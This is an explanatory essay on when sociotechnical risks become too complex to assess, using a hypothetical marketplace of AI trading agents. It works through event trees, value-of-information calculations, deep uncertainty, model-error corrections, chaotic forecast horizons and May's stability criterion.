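# When a Sociotechnical Risk Is Too Complex to Assess

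## What it means for a risk to be too complex to assess

A sociotechnical risk is the chance of harm from a system in which technology, people and institutions act on one another. Electricity grids and financial markets both carry such risks. The people who run or regulate these systems mostly work from estimates of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and which rule would reduce the risk to a tolerable level. For some systems, the model still produces an estimate, but the estimate no longer helps anyone choose what to do. A regulator may then do better to spend the effort on absorbing harm and recovering from it. It is hard to tell when a system has reached that point.

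In a hypothetical online marketplace, several thousand AI agents buy and sell goods for their owners. An autonomous agent is a person, firm or program that chooses its own actions in response to its surroundings, including other agents. These agents are programs from many different firms, and each sets its bids and prices by watching the rest. After some odd price swings, the operator has to decide whether to cap the number of trades an agent may make per minute. A cap would cost money. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research that much of the appeal of such agents is that they make trading cheap, and a cap would reduce that saving. Without a cap, the agents could react badly to one another and lose a lot of money before the staff noticed.

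The marketplace is invented, but it is close to what already exists. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let 69 agents trade its employees' belongings, with no human intervention once trading began. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) records 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a snowboard that its owner already had. The company added that policy and legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet". By October 2026, Meta's shopping agent Muse was a success, according to Mousicos (2026) in *Agentic AI*, though retailers may not want agents on their sites at all. Choudary (2026), in *Agents*, sees the shopper's agent as half of a market in which it deals directly with the seller's agent.

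### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

The standard tool for the operator's question is probabilistic risk assessment: list the ways the system can fail, give each a probability and a consequence, and combine them into an estimate of risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed such assessments for power plants in the 1970s. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the method a compact definition. A risk is a set of triplets,

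R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)},

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shortcut of multiplying probability by damage, because it makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. They wanted decision-makers to see the whole spread.

An event tree is one way to fill in the triplets. It starts from something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Suppose, using made-up figures, that ten times a year a selling agent on the marketplace posts a wildly wrong price. The first safeguard, the operator's price filter, misses one in ten of these errors. The buying agents' own spending checks miss one in five of those that get past the filter. Staff are the last safeguard, and they fail to halt trading in time in one in four of the remaining cases.

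| What happens | Times a year | Loss each time |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks the error | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | none |
| The filter fails, the spending checks hold | 10 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | $10,000 |
| Filter and checks fail, staff halt trading | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | $200,000 |
| All three fail | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | $5 million |

The last line is a once-in-twenty-years event, and it accounts for $250,000 of the $288,000 that the operator should expect to lose in an average year. Suppose the cap would cost $400,000 a year in lost fees and limit the worst loss to $1 million instead of $5 million. It would then save $4 million once every twenty years, or $200,000 a year on average. That is less than the lost fees, so on these numbers the operator should leave trading uncapped, unless a single $5 million loss would bankrupt the business. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to averages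 concerns this kind of loss.

### Where interacting agents break the method

The least reliable figures in that table are the 0.2 for the spending checks and the 0.25 for the staff, because both depend on what has already failed. The first must be the chance that the checks fail given that the filter has just failed, and the second must be the chance that the staff fail given that the filter and the checks both have. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts pay particular attention to problems that can disable more than one component at once. In a power plant, they can look for a shared pipe or power supply. On the marketplace, the shared component may be a way of reasoning common to thousands of nominally unrelated agents.

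*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for such habits. It simulated a market in which AI agents did both the buying and the selling. Every model tested strongly favored the first offer to arrive, so a quick reply helped a seller ten to thirty times as much as a better product did. The customers and businesses were synthetic, and a bias toward early offers is very different from a failed safeguard. Still, it is hard to treat buyers as independent when they all share a bias.

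Suppose that a price strange enough to get past the filter also tends to get past the spending checks, so that their failure rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and that the resulting rush is fast enough to raise the staff's failure rate from 0.25 to 0.5. All three safeguards then fail together 0.4 times a year, or once every two and a half years. The cap saves $1.6 million a year and the operator should plainly adopt it, even though no single safeguard's ordinary record has changed.

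A second assumption is that the list of scenarios is complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the large American assessment of nuclear accidents from 1975, objected that the true list is infinite and any analysis is finite, so an analysis could miss scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and proposed adding a category called "other" for the missing scenarios, and estimating its frequency from the fact that none of them has happened yet. They also observed that every alternative to building the reactor has the same gap, so the gap by itself is not an argument against reactors.

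The repair works better for an old industry than for a new market. If unlisted disasters happened at an average rate of one and a half a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in two years, so the operator of a marketplace with a clean two-year record has learned very little about "other". The list is also harder to write, because five thousand agents form about 12.5 million pairs, without counting groups of three. The operator can't get the list from the firms that built the agents, either. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned in 2025 that developers test mainly their own models and that no framework requires or enables them to test how their agents behave with other firms' agents, although agents that behave well alone can interact badly. The argument that every option shares the gap is also limited, because the options may not share it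 equally. For example, a cap on trading slows down some disasters that nobody listed.

After six decades in the field, Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, still ranked incompleteness above every other criticism of quantitative risk analysis. Garrick attributed the problem mostly to a lack of effort, since analysts know how to do more complete assessments but regulations do not require them to. That seems right for power plants, but much less clearly right for a market whose participants keep inventing new behaviour.

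The remaining assumption is that behaviour stays stable. To estimate how often a turbine trips, an analyst pools its record with those of similar turbines, which works because next year's turbine will behave much like last year's. Trading agents are less stable, because developers replace their models and the agents respond to whatever the operator does. If the operator caps each agent's trades, some owners will register more agents. The control then creates part of the risk, which makes it an example of endogenous risk, meaning risk that arises from the agents' responses to one another and to the rules rather than from an outside shock. In *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, Logan, Rachunok and colleagues (2026) give endogenous risk as one reason to extend Kaplan and Garrick's framework, which in their view assumes a bounded system whose consequences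 an analyst can trace. Small trials are not a safe guide either, since the agents' performance in Bansal and colleagues' simulation fell sharply as the market grew.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight complained that people used the word "risk" both for quantities they can measure, like the share of warehouses that burn down in a year, and for things nobody can measure. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind and called the other "uncertainty". He thought the two so different that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". The practical difference is that a firm can insure against a risk, and so treat it as one more cost.

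Kaplan and Garrick would not have accepted the division in that form. They treat a probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge, so an assessor can always give one, even for the category "other", and thin data are a reason to use probability. This is a fair reply to the claim that no number exists, but it is less help to an operator who wants to know whether to act on the number. Kaplan and Garrick also held that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same assessment, which does not hold in practice.

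This condition is called deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as existing when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. The marketplace could easily have all three problems at once. One engineer might model the agents as independent shoppers and another as a herd, and neither could show that the other's failure rates are wrong. Sellers care about fees, while a consumer authority cares about the household whose agent spent the rent money, and no amount of data would settle that disagreement. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that under such conditions the usual prediction-based methods can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions.

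### Four complaints that sound alike

A system's having many parts is the weakest reason to call its risk "too complex to assess," though it may be all that someone using the phrase means. Such a system takes a long time to analyze, but the analysis can sometimes be perfectly good. A nuclear plant has many parts, yet the NRC describes the uncertainties in estimates of core damage as relatively small because engineers understand the protective systems so well. The estimates get worse further from the reactor, where health effects depend on factors such as wind direction. Logan and colleagues likewise distinguish the traits of a system from the gaps in what people know about it.

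Someone who calls a risk too complex to assess may mean that there is too little data. That problem, at least, can be addressed by running more trials. Anthropic ran four versions of its office market side by side, partly to avoid mistaking luck for a pattern, and a marketplace operator could simulate thousands of trading days. This approach fails only if the agents change faster than the data can be collected, or if the simulated market is too small to behave like the real one.

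A stronger claim is that nobody could predict the system even with perfect records. Kwakkel's *Managing deep uncertainty* lists intrinsic limits to predictability as a source of deep uncertainty, separate from conflicting perspectives and the continual change of complex systems. Randomness alone is weak support for this claim, though people sometimes cite it by pointing out, as SIPRI does, that AI agents may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Casinos plan around the randomness of dice, and an operator can similarly plan by knowing roughly how many failures to expect each year, without knowing when each will happen.

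The last complaint is that the estimate would not change the decision. It concerns the choice instead of the system, and it is the one by which a risk model should be judged. The other complaints are matters of degree with no natural threshold, since every system has some number of parts and every dataset has gaps. The decision provides that threshold. Kaplan and Garrick also insisted in their conclusion that the purpose of risk analysis is always to inform an underlying decision, which depends on costs and benefits as well.

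If the cap costs the operator $400,000 a year and saves $4 million per disaster, it pays for itself when all three safeguards fail together more than once in ten years. The dispute about herds and habits therefore matters to this decision only if it affects whether the rate is above or below that threshold. If the cap cost $20,000 a year, the operator should adopt it whether disasters come every twenty years or every two and a half. If it cost $3 million a year, the operator should refuse it in both cases. The model's quality matters only at costs where the right choice depends on how often disasters come. At those costs, if a month of testing could settle the question, the operator should pay for it (decision analysts call the measure of what such testing is worth the value of information). If no test could settle it before the decision is due, the risk is too complex to assess *for that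 decision*, and the operator must choose on other grounds.

Whether a risk is too complex to assess depends on who is deciding and what options they have. A regulator who counts shoppers' losses as well as the operator's would have a different break-even point, and might find the same model adequate. Applying the test only to the final figure can also overlook other benefits of an assessment. The NRC credits risk assessments with exposing subtle weaknesses in plants, which the owners then fixed. Similarly, an event tree whose final figure is too uncertain to use may still show that the risk depends on the spending checks, which gives the operator the new option of improving them.

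### Governing by prediction and governing by resilience

Prediction-based governance sets rules and limits according to estimates of how likely and how bad particular harms are. An operator who relied only on prediction would ban the trading patterns that the model flags and set the cap at the level the event tree indicated. Resilience-based governance builds the capacity to limit damage, recover and adapt, whatever the cause. An operator who relied only on resilience would keep a reserve to repay shoppers, make every trade reversible for a day, and rehearse running the site with the agents switched off.

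Hardly anyone takes either extreme, and some researchers have devised schemes for matching the mix of approaches to the kind of uncertainty. Nuclear regulation, the field most closely associated with risk assessment, also relies on safety margins and on "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. The NRC treats these protections and better estimates as partly interchangeable. A regulator can require margins wide enough to cover the uncertainty, or reduce the uncertainty and accept a narrower margin for the same confidence. Garrick wanted to combine the two more closely by including a model of recovery in every plant's risk assessment, so that the owners would know which systems most need to survive an accident. The trading cap also combines the two. Someone has to estimate where to set it, but once in place it limits losses from causes that nobody foresaw.

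Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, would move AI regulation well toward the resilient end. Howell applies Knight's distinction to generative AI and concludes that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can know in advance, so regulators should put more weight on redress after the fact, with insurance as a promising route. The case for redress follows from Knight more easily than the case for insurance, because insurers have to set a premium and Knight's uncertainty gives them no basis for one. An insurer of the marketplace would want to know how often all three safeguards fail together, which the operator could not tell them.

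## The value of information as a test of a risk model

The marketplace operator wanted to know whether to pay for more testing before deciding on a trading cap. Decision analysts answer this kind of question by calculating the value of the information, which is how much more the operator can expect to earn, on average, by learning something before choosing than by choosing now. The same calculation can test a risk model, because consulting a model is one way of learning something before choosing.

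A simplified version of the marketplace shows how this works. The operator estimates a 5% chance each year of a cascade, in which the agents' reactions to one another spread a bad price through the whole market. The payoffs are invented and are in units of $100,000.

| | Year without a cascade (95%) | Year with a cascade (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped trading | 10 | −90 | 5.0 |
| Capped trading | 4 | −6 | 3.5 |

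At its current estimate of a 5% chance of a cascade, the operator should leave trading uncapped, which is worth 5.0 on average. If the chance is p, uncapped trading earns 10 − 100p on average and capped trading earns 4 − 10p. The two are equal when p is 6/90, or about 6.7%, so a slightly higher estimate would make the cap the better choice.

Now suppose that the operator could hire an infallible forecaster. It would leave trading uncapped in the years without a cascade and earn 10, and impose the cap in the others and lose 6, for an average of 9.2. Perfect information would therefore add 4.2, or $420,000 a year. Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond expected values*, give the general formula for this quantity, the expected value of perfect information:

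EVPI = Eₛ[ maxₐ V(a, s) ] − maxₐ Eₛ[ V(a, s) ]

V(a, s) is the payoff of action a when the world is in state s, Eₛ is the probability-weighted average over the states, and maxₐ means taking the best action. In the first term, the operator picks an action after learning the state. In the second, it must pick a single action for all states. An operator that cares only about averages should turn down any model that costs more than $420,000 a year, regardless of how the model works.

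A real model gives an imperfect reading, x, which only shifts the probabilities. Its worth is the expected value of sample information:

EVSI = Eₓ[ maxₐ E[ V(a, s) | x ] ] − maxₐ Eₛ[ V(a, s) ]

The operator sees the reading, revises the probability of each state and picks the best action given those probabilities. The first term averages the result over all possible readings.

### Skill without value

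Suppose a model warns of a cascade in 60% of the years that have one and in 40% of the years that don't. Out of 1,000 years, 50 have a cascade, so the model gives 30 correct warnings and 380 false alarms. After a warning, the chance of a cascade is 30 in 410, or 7.3%, which is above the break-even point, so the operator should impose the cap. Each correct warning then saves 84 and each false alarm costs 6, for a net gain of 2,520 − 2,280 = 240 over the thousand years. The model is worth 0.24 a year, or $24,000, about a seventeenth of the value of perfect information.

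A slightly weaker model warns in 55% of cascade years and 45% of other years. It still has skill, because a warning raises the chance of a cascade from 5% to 6%, and a statistician with a long enough record could show that it beats guessing. But 6% is below the 6.7% needed to justify a cap, so the operator should leave trading uncapped whether or not the model warns, and the model adds nothing to the decision.

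Bayes' rule gives the threshold that separates the two models. A warning multiplies the odds of a cascade by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of warnings in cascade years divided by the rate in other years. The operator starts from odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Because a needless cap costs 6 and a missed cascade costs 84, capping is worthwhile once the odds are better than 6 to 84, or 1 to 14. A warning therefore needs a likelihood ratio above 19/14, or about 1.36. The first model's ratio of 1.5 is high enough, but the second's ratio of 1.22 is not. The simulation's realism, detail and number of agents affect the value of a warning only by changing this ratio.

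The required ratio also depends on the operator's starting estimate of the chance of a cascade. If that estimate were 10%, the operator would cap trading by default, and only an all-clear could change that decision. An all-clear from the better model would lower the estimate to 6.9%, which is still too high to lift the cap. That model has value only for an operator whose starting estimate is between about 4.5% and 9.7%.

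The average value of a test also doesn't show how often its result would make no difference. Akinlotan and colleagues reworked a case in which wildlife managers could test a site for disease before moving frogs there. The test was worth about 10 frogs on average, but there was a 40% chance that its result would add nothing because the plan would stay the same. In a second case, a trial release of turtles had a 94% chance of improving the design of a later, larger release, but the expected gain in survival was only 3%. They suggest that managers who dislike wasted effort should see the chance of a useless result alongside the average. That chance seems most relevant when testing delays something urgent. Otherwise, a useless test wastes only the money spent on it, which the ordinary calculation already includes.

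### Which uncertainties are worth reducing

Knowing which years will have a cascade would be worth $420,000, but research may not be able to provide that knowledge. In *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) separate inherent randomness, which nobody can reduce, from gaps in knowledge, which study can close. Suppose the marketplace operator's 5% is an even split between two theories, one that cascades come in 2% of years and the other that they come in 8%. If research established the 2% theory, the operator would leave trading uncapped and expect 8.0. If it established the 8% theory, the operator would impose the cap and expect 3.2. The average is 5.6, so settling the dispute completely would add only 0.6, or $60,000. If the theories had been 4% and 6%, settling the dispute would have been worth nothing, because both are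 below the break-even point.

*Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (Chávez and Henrion, 2013) explains that an input can strongly affect a risk model's output without ever changing which option is best. Ranking inputs by their effect on the output, as many analysts do, can therefore mislead. Straub and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's search for a nuclear waste repository, where geologists assessed how likely erosion was to expose the waste at each of three candidate sites within a million years. A factor that raised the risk at every site would change the estimates but not the ranking of the sites, while a smaller factor that affected only one site might change the choice.

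Chávez and Henrion also warn that learning two things together can be worth more or less than the sum of the values of learning each alone. On the marketplace, knowing the price filter's failure rate may be of little use until the operator also knows whether the agents' spending checks fail at the same time.

Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, apply the same reasoning to work on the model itself. An analyst can refine a model's numbers, redefine its states and options, or add variables on which the others depend. In their running example, a host must decide whether to hold a party indoors or outdoors, and outcomes are scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If the host puts the chance of rain at about 40%, the expected score is 0.61 indoors and 0.60 outdoors. If more careful thought could move that estimate anywhere between 30% and 50%, with equal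 likelihood, it would raise the expected score by about 0.022, because the host might then choose to hold the party outdoors.

Poh and Horvitz subtract the cost of the analyst's time and any extra computing from this gain. The analyst makes the refinement with the highest net value, recalculates the values, and stops when every remaining refinement would cost more than its expected gain. An analyst who looks only one step ahead may stop too early, because two refinements may be worthwhile only together, so Poh and Horvitz suggest sometimes looking two steps ahead.

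To calculate the gain, an analyst needs a probability distribution over what they will conclude after doing the work. Poh and Horvitz suspect that experienced analysts have reliable expectations about this, and propose that automated systems collect statistics on how earlier refinements turned out. Reliable expectations are plausible for someone who has modelled forty power plants, but an analyst facing the first market of its kind has no earlier cases to draw on and may badly misjudge how much another month of modelling would reveal.

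Adding an option is also a refinement, and it can be worth far more than a better forecast. Suppose the operator thinks of an automatic halt, which would earn 8 in an ordinary year and lose 20 in a cascade year. At a 5% chance of a cascade, the halt averages 6.6, which is 1.6 more than the best choice so far. The better of the two warning models added only 0.24. The halt is also the best of the three options for any chance of a cascade between about 2.8% and 22%. A warning from the better model raises the estimate to 7.3% and an all-clear lowers it to 3.4%, so the operator would choose the halt either way, and the model that was worth $24,000 is now worth nothing.

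### What applied studies have found

One of the clearest applied cases is a 2009 study of North Sea herring by Mäntyniemi and colleagues. Biologists had two theories of how the stock reproduces. As the number of parents grows, the number of young either levels off or peaks and then declines. The theories imply different levels of fishing. *Optimal design of observational studies* (Karvanen, Vanhatalo and colleagues, 2017) reports that the industry should have paid at most 240 million Norwegian kroner to settle the question for good, which was only 1.6% of what the best policy would yield with the question still open.

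A research programme costing 20 million kroner would be well worth the money if it could settle the question, but a fishery that never settled it would still do nearly as well as possible. Most of the time, ignorance about the biology did not prevent a good decision.

Scientific advice on herring can still be valuable despite this result. *Comparison of two periods of North Sea herring stock management* (2007) concluded that the gains from managing the stock successfully had far outweighed the cost of good advice. That finding concerns the value of having assessments at all, so it is compatible with the result above, which concerns the value of removing one remaining doubt. The 2007 comparison also stressed that the managers needed the authority to act. Without that authority, even accurate information has no value because it cannot change what anyone does.

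It is harder to say how often more data would leave the action unchanged. Akinlotan and colleagues expect that acting without further measurement will commonly be best in conservation. Bolam, Grainger and colleagues (2019), in *Using the value of information to improve conservation decision making*, describe the method's use in that field as still at an early stage. Myrseth, Enberg and colleagues (2011), in *Do accurate stock estimates increase harvest and reduce variability in fisheries yields?*, note that few studies had assessed what is gained from the large effort put into counting fish. Medicine has done more than any other field to develop the method, according to Straub and colleagues. Even there, a count of published results would probably understate how often more data make no difference, since few people commission a value-of-information study for a decision that already looks settled.

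### Choosing without an agreed probability

All these calculations start from the operator's 5%. People cannot agree on that number under deep uncertainty, so the method may fail where it is most wanted. Even established fields often lack the inputs. Nicol, Brazill-Boast and colleagues (2019) observe in *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity* that conservation plans rarely state how likely their measures are to succeed.

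One reply is that rough probabilities are unavoidable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risks of AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against the launch. Risk managers routinely use imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. The reply is right that the choice can't be avoided, because an operator that leaves trading uncapped is in effect betting that the chance of a cascade is below 6.7%, even if it never writes a number down. But having to bet does not make the estimate good enough to calculate what a model is worth. The calculated value falls from 0.24 to zero when the starting estimate moves from 5% to 4.5%.

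A less demanding approach uses a range of probabilities. If experts all put the chance of a cascade between 1% and 4%, they don't need to agree on a figure, because the operator should leave trading uncapped at any probability in that range. The approach fails only when the range includes the break-even point, as a range of 2% to 8% would.

Analysts can also compare options without averaging over the range. In robust decision making, developed by researchers at RAND, they test each option in a large number of plausible futures and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They often measure this by regret, the gap between what an option earns and what the best option would have earned. On a range of 2% to 8%, uncapped trading has its largest regret at 8%, where it earns 1.2 less than the cap on average, and the cap has its largest regret at 2%, where it earns 4.2 less than uncapped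 trading. An operator that wants to minimize its largest regret would therefore leave trading uncapped, but it would choose the cap if the top of the range rose past about 11%. The choice can therefore depend on who sets the top of the range, and a pessimist with no evidence could change it by proposing 15%.

Info-gap analysis, devised by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, instead starts from the best available estimate and a minimum acceptable result, and calculates how wrong the estimate could be before each option misses the minimum. Suppose the operator needs to average at least 2.0 to stay in business. Uncapped trading meets that minimum if the chance of a cascade is at most 8%, and capped trading if it is at most 20%. With a best estimate of 5%, capped trading tolerates a much larger error, so it is more robust, even though uncapped trading has the better average. If the operator needs 3.5,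 capped trading has no room for error and uncapped trading is more robust.

This replaces a question about cascades with one about the operator's own finances, which the operator can probably answer better. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has objected that the analysis searches outward from an estimate that may be far from the truth. This objection is serious if the 5% was a guess, because an option that tolerates an error of fifteen percentage points around a bad guess may still be a bad option. None of these methods can supply a missing probability. They are most useful when the same option is best from several starting points, as the automatic halt would be for most plausible rates.

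### The chance that the argument is wrong

A risk model can also give a very confident probability that nobody should take at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the probability that a decision-maker needs is

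P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw. Suppose also that, if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total probability, a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

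An error rate of one in a thousand is at the low end of an estimate cited by Ord and colleagues, that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all journals applied the scrutiny that leading ones do. Errors can arise in the background theory, in the model built from it, or in the arithmetic. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one isotope of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

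One of their examples is a safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The study put the chance that the machine would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the study's estimate.

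The study turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the survival of planets and stars, without allowing for the fact that observers can exist only where their own planet has survived. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the gap in 2005. They corrected the estimate and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not concealed a danger, but nobody knew that during those five years.

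*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme estimate from a physicist speaking in Oxford, who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. A court that took the figure literally could dismiss any worry, but physicists make mistakes far too often to justify that much confidence.

Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could lower a high estimate and would hardly change an ordinary one, such as 10%. It pushes very small estimates upward because almost any alternative is larger. They also answer the objection that their argument proves too much, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. *Not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to do so, they reply, and the two possibilities cancel. An assessor can also shrink the second term, though never to zero, by adding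 independent arguments. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider did this with three lines of defence, all of which would have to fail.

The correction changes the marketplace operator's decision only if it moves the probability of a cascade past the break-even point. Suppose that a model puts this probability at 0.1%, but that it would be 20% if the model were unsound. If the model has a 10% chance of being unsound, the overall probability is about 2.1%, and the operator should still leave trading uncapped even though this is some twenty times the model's figure. If the chance is 40%, the overall probability is about 8.1% and the operator should impose the cap. The 20% is an input that the formula does not provide. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what the equivalent number should be in their main case, the Large Hadron Collider, so the decision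 may rest on a judgement that the model does not inform.

### When a wrong model is worse than none

By the formulas above, information never has negative value before subtracting its cost, because the operator can always ignore it. A wrong model can also be useful. Ord and colleagues note that Newton's mechanics is wrong but adequate for many purposes. Similarly, the marketplace model could be wrong about every individual agent and still produce warnings in the right years often enough to be useful.

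A risk model does harm when people act on it and it is worse than they think. If the operator imposed the cap whenever the weaker model warned, it would lose about 0.26 a year more than if it ignored the model, because the false alarms would cost more than the correct warnings saved. The better model also has little margin for error. It gives false alarms in 40% of ordinary years, so following its warnings reduces losses only if they come in more than about 54% of cascade years. If the agents' developers replaced their software and that rate fell from 60% to 50%, an operator that kept following the warnings would lose more than if it ignored them.

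False reassurance can cost more. Suppose that the true chance of a cascade is 10% and that an operator with no model would have imposed the cap out of caution, earning 3.0 on average. If the operator instead lifts the cap because a model puts the chance at 1%, its average earnings fall to zero. It loses $300,000 a year, plus the price of the software. Mäntyniemi and colleagues calculated a similar quantity for herring, the "price of overconfidence": the expected loss from setting the level of fishing as if one theory were certainly true. The same kind of error has occurred on a much larger scale in financial crises.

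*The use of multiple models within an organisation* (Dent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) argues that nobody can tell whether a model adds value to a decision without knowing how uncertain its forecasts are. It also warns against treating inconsistent models as equivalent, which could easily happen if the operator's engineers and its insurer each brought their own. Forecast uncertainty is hard to measure for rare events. Telling a model that catches 60% of cascades from one that catches 54% would take a few hundred cascades, or several thousand years of records at one cascade every twenty years. The operator would have to test the model on simulated cascades instead, and would need some reason to believe the simulation.

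## Mathematical limits on predicting interacting agents

An operator that tests its risk model on simulated cascades has to trust the simulation. More data and better engineering will usually improve the simulation, but only up to a point, because mathematicians have proved that some systems stay hard to predict however well they are measured. Each proof concerns an idealized model, so the limit applies to the marketplace only if the marketplace resembles that model closely enough. Even then, the limit may concern something the operator does not need to know.

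### How quickly small errors grow

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes, even though the system follows a fixed rule with no randomness in it. Suppose the operator's picture of current prices is wrong by a small amount ε. The error grows exponentially at a rate λ, known as the Lyapunov exponent, so after a time t it is about ε e^(λt). The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the operator can tolerate. Setting ε e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast is accurate enough for its purpose:

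T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

Measuring ten times more accurately divides ε by ten, which adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon. If errors on the marketplace double every hour, λ is about 0.69 per hour. An operator that knows current prices to within 0.1% and can tolerate an error of 10% then has a horizon of 6.6 hours. Knowing prices to within 0.01% would extend it to 10 hours, and a further tenfold improvement would extend it to 13.3 hours. Each tenfold improvement adds the same 3.3 hours, though each probably costs more than the last.

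*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives the same formula, with an extra constant, as a limit that no algorithm can exceed. This is slightly too strong, because some starting errors shrink for a while and no error can exceed the system's range of possible states. The formula describes how a small error typically grows.

It also assumes the operator's model is perfect. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) analyzes a model that adds a small new error at every step, where each new error then grows just as an error in the starting data would. Suppose the marketplace model adds an error of 0.1% every hour and errors still double hourly. Even if the operator knew the starting prices exactly, the forecast would be off by 10% after about 6.7 hours. Past a certain point, then, the operator should stop paying for better price data and improve the model instead.

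The operator can estimate λ by running its simulation twice with slightly different starting prices and timing how fast the two runs separate. This gives the simulation's λ, which may differ from the market's. Wang trained neural networks on a standard chaotic test system with 40 variables. A network designed around the system's symmetry recovered the growth rates accurately, but an ordinary network trained on the same data gave a fastest rate about 3.4 times the true one. That error would make the horizon seem less than a third of its true length.

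Whether a prediction horizon is long enough depends on how much time the operator needs to act. Six hours is enough to halt trading but too short to change a contract that requires a month's notice. The decision about a trading cap depends on how many cascades happen in a year, and chaos does not prevent estimating that number.

### Size and stability

Another group of results concerns whether a system with many interacting parts will settle down after a small disturbance. Robert May studied this in 1972 with a model of an ecosystem near equilibrium, where populations hold steady. Each species on its own would return to equilibrium at the same rate, which May set to 1. May then connected the species at random. In the notation of Jacquet (2016), S is the number of species, C is the chance that any two of them interact, and σ is the standard deviation of the interaction strengths, which average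 zero. When S is large, the system is almost certainly stable if

σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1.

*Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) explains geometrically why systems with random interactions can become unstable. Any small disturbance is a mixture of patterns, each of which grows or shrinks at a rate given by an eigenvalue of the interaction matrix. With random interactions, the eigenvalues fill a disc in the complex plane, centred at −1 with radius σ√(SC). Patterns die away if their eigenvalues lie to the left of zero. Once the radius exceeds 1, part of the disc extends to the right of zero and some disturbances grow.

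Suppose that every interaction has a strength of either +0.2 or −0.2, chosen at random. A system of 100 species is stable if fewer than 25% of the possible pairs interact, and a system of 1,000 species if fewer than 2.5% do. In both cases, each species can interact with about 25 others. The marketplace could therefore grow from 100 agents to 1,000 and remain stable, provided that each agent still dealt with only about two dozen others. If every agent instead reacted to 10% of the others, the maximum interaction strength compatible with stability would fall from about 0.32 to 0.10 with this growth.

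In 2011, Haldane and May extended the analogy to banks, using deliberately simplified models to compare banking networks with food webs and with the networks through which infections spread. They were concerned that banks had judged new financial instruments by the risk to each institution and had given almost no thought to the stability of the whole system. *PNAS Publication* (2016), a summary by FINEXUS, a research centre at the University of Zurich, mentions a later proof of a version of May's theorem for financial networks. The proof explains why these networks can become unstable as they grow larger and denser.

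The usual objection to May's formula is that real networks are not random. Jacquet points out that complex ecosystems such as tropical forests and coral reefs are common, although the theory makes them unlikely. Even small calculations show that structure matters a great deal. If the strength stays at 0.2 but each pair consists of a predator and its prey, so that one gains exactly what the other loses, the system is stable at any size. If every interaction is +0.2, all the agents push one another in the same direction, so the effects add up instead of partly cancelling and the limit falls from 25 partners to five. Agents that copy one another's prices are closer to this last case, so May's formula would make their market look safer than it is.

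However, making a model more realistic does not always make it more stable. Allesina and Tang proved that predator–prey networks are less likely to be stable when they have the structure of a real food web, or when most of their interactions are weak. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, notes that May's conclusion retains some force despite decades of criticism of his assumptions.

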